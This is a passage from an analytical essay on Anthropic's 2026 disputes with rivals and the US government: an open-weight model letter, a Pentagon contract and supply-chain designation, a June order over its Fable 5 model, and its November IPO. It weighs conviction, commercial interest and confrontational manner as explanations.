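OpenAI had also been warning about Chinese open-weight models, at times more harshly than Anthropic. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote on X that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism" and called that future "a dystopian hellscape", according to Scientific American. He also called such models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI progress. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz replied, "What a stupid thing to say", according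 to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*.

Amodei wrote nothing so hostile in Anthropic's July post, but OpenAI signed the letter within about a day, and the critics focused on Anthropic. OpenAI was not necessarily being hypocritical, because one executive's posts don't commit a company. Google better fits the description of a quiet rival. Like Anthropic, it sells closed models and left its name off at first, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) notes. It then signed without a public explanation.

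The Pentagon dispute followed a similar course. OpenAI said it opposed much the same military uses as Anthropic, but accepted the "all lawful uses" clause and negotiated further wording afterwards. Anthropic's support came from employees of rival companies rather than from the companies themselves.

The labs were closer on regulation. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed Illinois's SB 315 in the same week of May. OpenAI's Chris Lehane uses the term "reverse federalism" for this approach, in which states lead by passing similar laws. Altman told reporters that OpenAI's researchers also helped shape the employees' petition on pacing, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

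### Reactions to the missing signature

David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, made the sharpest criticism. By 27 July he had written on X that "they won't stop until they kneecap open source" and that the rest of the industry should "watch these guys like a hawk", The Next Web reported. Bill Gurley of the investment firm Benchmark attributed Anthropic's reluctance to its economic strategy. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese open-model startup 01.AI, wrote that the companies missing from the letter were "far more interesting" than those on it, and tagged Claude.

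Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence contractor Palantir, joined in that day. Fox Business' *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp* reports an interview in which he said he was "not anti-Anthropic" but that companies that want to win "have to compete on the battlefield". His main complaint was that a ban would deny American businesses models that foreign competitors could still use. Amodei published his own objections to such a ban a few hours later, so the two men largely agreed on that point.

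These critics had interests too. Lee's startup builds open models, Palantir was building a government platform on such models with Nvidia, and Sacks and Gurley are technology investors. Forlini (2026) wrote in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that she was "honestly not buying what any of these guys are saying". Her scepticism is fair, but it doesn't show whose argument is better.

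Other remarks from around that time were not about the signature. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, said on 24 July, the day the letter came out, that "there is no AI company more hostile to the warfighter", but he was talking about military use. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had defended Anthropic nine months earlier, after Sacks accused the company of regulatory capture (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). His support shows that the quarrel with Sacks began before the letter, but he could not have been endorsing Anthropic's later decision about signing it.

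Independent researchers paid more attention to the models and the threat of regulation. On 12 July, Lambert (2026) warned in *6 months to live for open models* that government action could make open models "a permanent second class citizen". He took this threat more seriously than earlier ones because the government had already acted against closed models of similar ability. The June order, which Anthropic had fought, therefore helped to alarm supporters of open models.

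The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave Anthropic some factual support in *On Kimi K3*. He called Moonshot's model very good but "somewhat distilled", and put it at least four months behind the closed frontier, with six as his best guess. That is consistent with what Amodei says distillation can achieve, but it doesn't bear on whether Anthropic should have signed the letter.

### Conviction about risk

If Anthropic acts on a settled belief that powerful AI is dangerous, it should take its positions before they become useful and keep them when they cost money. It has mostly done so. In 2023 Amodei warned senators about uncontrolled releases, and he wanted strict chip controls before Kimi K3 existed.

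The Pentagon dispute is the best evidence that Anthropic acted from conviction. It called mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights, and it kept both of its limits when Hegseth threatened the designation. Amodei's calls for testing and pacing are also consistent with conviction, since both could delay Anthropic's own products.

Fear of misuse explains the June dispute less well. A company whose main fear was misuse might have taken Fable 5 offline first, as officials wanted, and argued about the jailbreak later. Anthropic argued first. It had good technical grounds, but it was also asking officials to trust its judgement of its own product, even though it says in its proposals for regulation that developers should not have the last word on their own safety.

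Anthropic also gave up a voluntary commitment to pause that might have restrained it. It did so in the week of the Pentagon's deadline, which Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* covers. Anthropic later argued that another lab would take the lead if it stopped alone, which may well be right but is also convenient for a company near the front.

Anthropic's belief in the risk does not explain why the measures it favours often burden its competitors more than itself. Its best reply is that the belief came first. A company that thinks nobody should publish dangerous weights will sell closed models, and rules based on the same belief will then suit its business. This is plausible for the main policies but less convincing for details such as a government channel for reporting distillation, which a safety law could omit without making anyone less safe from a biological weapon.

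### Commercial interest

Anthropic did not back a ban on Chinese models, did not accept the Pentagon terms that its rivals accepted, and did not avoid fights with the government before selling shares. A company that only wanted to make money would probably have done all three.

The Pentagon agreement was worth $200 million over two years, a little over 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue pace at the end of 2025. But Anthropic said the government's "unprecedented campaign of retaliation" could cost it billions of dollars, according to MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*. Six investors who spoke to Fortune (2026) in March disagreed about how Anthropic was handling the dispute.

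Commercial interest explains Anthropic's position better in the other disputes. It explains why Anthropic fought to put Fable 5 back on sale, wants the government to deter distillation, and restricted customers' use of Fable 5 for building rival models. A slowdown might also preserve Anthropic's lead.

It explains the refusal to sign only in part, because Google and OpenAI sell closed models too, and signing obliged nobody to publish weights.

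Self-interest could still explain Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon if its long-term interests count. Semafor wrote in June that most of Anthropic's conflicts with the White House had strengthened its reputation among the engineers it wanted to hire, so the refusal may have been good business. But if refusing a contract and accepting one both count as self-interest, the explanation fits whatever Anthropic does, and nobody can test it.

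The argument became more personal in August. The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei suggest that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Sasha de Marigny, who runs Anthropic's communications, called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks noted that Amodei had not denied it himself. Baker's account is second-hand and his sources are unnamed, so it does little to establish whether Amodei made the remark.

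Sacks made a better argument in the same exchange, writing that Amodei thinks advanced AI is too powerful to distribute while his critics think it is "too powerful to centralize". This objection doesn't depend on Amodei being insincere. If his rules leave a handful of companies in control of the most capable models, those companies will have great power whatever their motives.

Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow the frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors", through exemptions based on revenue, spending or a model's abilities. He also argued that open models only partly solve the problem of concentrated power, because training and running them takes computing power that few companies have. Both points are right but limited. The exemptions protect startups, but would not protect a large developer of open models such as Meta, which is the kind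 of company most able to challenge a closed lab.

### A confrontational manner

Axios attributed part of the trouble to style, writing that Anthropic is more willing than OpenAI to be "openly confrontational" even when their views are not far apart. OpenAI's easier year fits that explanation. It accepted the Pentagon's clause before seeking more protection. It held back GPT-5.6 when officials asked, and Altman complained only mildly. In July it signed the letter and continued to sell closed models. Each time, OpenAI made the public gesture the other side wanted without having to change its own plans much.

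Officials complained about Anthropic's manner. Hegseth wrote that it had delivered "a master class in arrogance and betrayal", as quoted in *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a ‘Supply Chain Risk’* (2026). Michael called Amodei "a liar" with a "God-complex", according to Transformer. Semafor reported that Anthropic had "brushed off" the White House's concerns about Fable 5. Even J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds, an investor who told Fortune that he respected the company's positions on surveillance and weapons, was disappointed that a national security matter was "being aired in public".

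But most of these people were in a dispute with Anthropic, and a refusal can seem arrogant even when a supplier phrases it politely. Amodei wrote courteous emails to Michael and offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. A more diplomatic company might have avoided the designation that Judge Lin found to be retaliation, but that doesn't make the government's reaction to criticism lawful.

Anthropic's manner also explains July less well than it first appears. The company said nothing about the letter for three days, which was a mistake of communication more than aggression. On pacing, Amodei was as blunt as ever, and OpenAI's leaders moved closer to his position.

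Political loyalty may explain some of the apparent difference in tone. Forlini reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, became one of Trump's biggest donors with a $26 million gift to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump committee. Anthropic gave its largest known political donation to a group that backs AI safeguards. OpenAI still received the request to delay GPT-5.6, and there is no public evidence that Brockman's gift led to better treatment. Even so, the gift makes the two companies harder to compare.

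Anthropic's manner seems to best explain why it so often stood alone, particularly if manner includes an unwillingness to make symbolic concessions. But manner explains very little about why Anthropic held its views. Conviction better explains its views in the dispute over military use, where it risked the most. Commercial interest is more useful for understanding its fight over the June order and the detailed provisions of its policy proposals.

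### What isolation had cost by December

Anthropic's business grew rapidly throughout the disputes. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that the company's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August, up from $47 billion in May. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus showed revenue of nearly $4.6 billion for all of 2025 and $11.5 billion for a single quarter of 2026.

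The share sale went ahead in November. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* that the price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, about four times its valuation when the Pentagon dispute began. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Stan (2026) notes in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares closed just above $97 on 19 November, the first day of trading, although American stock indexes had hit seven-month lows.

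Investors were backing a company with a mixed profit record. *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history* (Collins, 2026) reports losses of more than $80 billion this year. Bloomberg had earlier reported positive adjusted operating income, which leaves out some costs. The policy disputes can explain only a small part of losses that large. Anthropic estimates the damage from the designation at billions of dollars. The June shutdown lasted 19 days, and at May's pace the whole company would bring in about $2.5 billion in revenue over that time. Its other models stayed on sale, so the revenue it lost directly must have been lower.

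Anthropic's results are strong evidence that isolation was not ruining the company. But nobody can say how much faster it would have grown on good terms with everyone, and some effects may take time to appear, as government suppliers choose models for projects that will run for years.

The harm to Anthropic in Washington is easier to see. Bove described relations in July as an "uneasy truce", after Anthropic had promised closer cooperation on testing. The truce did not extend to the Pentagon. In September the D.C. Circuit found "ample support" for the remaining supply chain risk designation, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). By then, Anthropic's main rivals had agreements for classified work.

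Anthropic's influence on policy was mixed. The government tightened chip controls and condemned covert distillation, steps many officials wanted to take anyway. It also kept model testing voluntary and exempted cheaper open models. Anthropic's isolation may have weakened its case for mandatory tests, but better-connected labs did not persuade the administration to require them either.

The June order also hurts other American labs to some degree. Kahn cites a Financial Times report that the British government is studying what the country would lose if it were cut off from the leading American models, including OpenAI's. Anthropic is the most directly exposed because the June controls could return, and its public shareholders have shared that risk since November.
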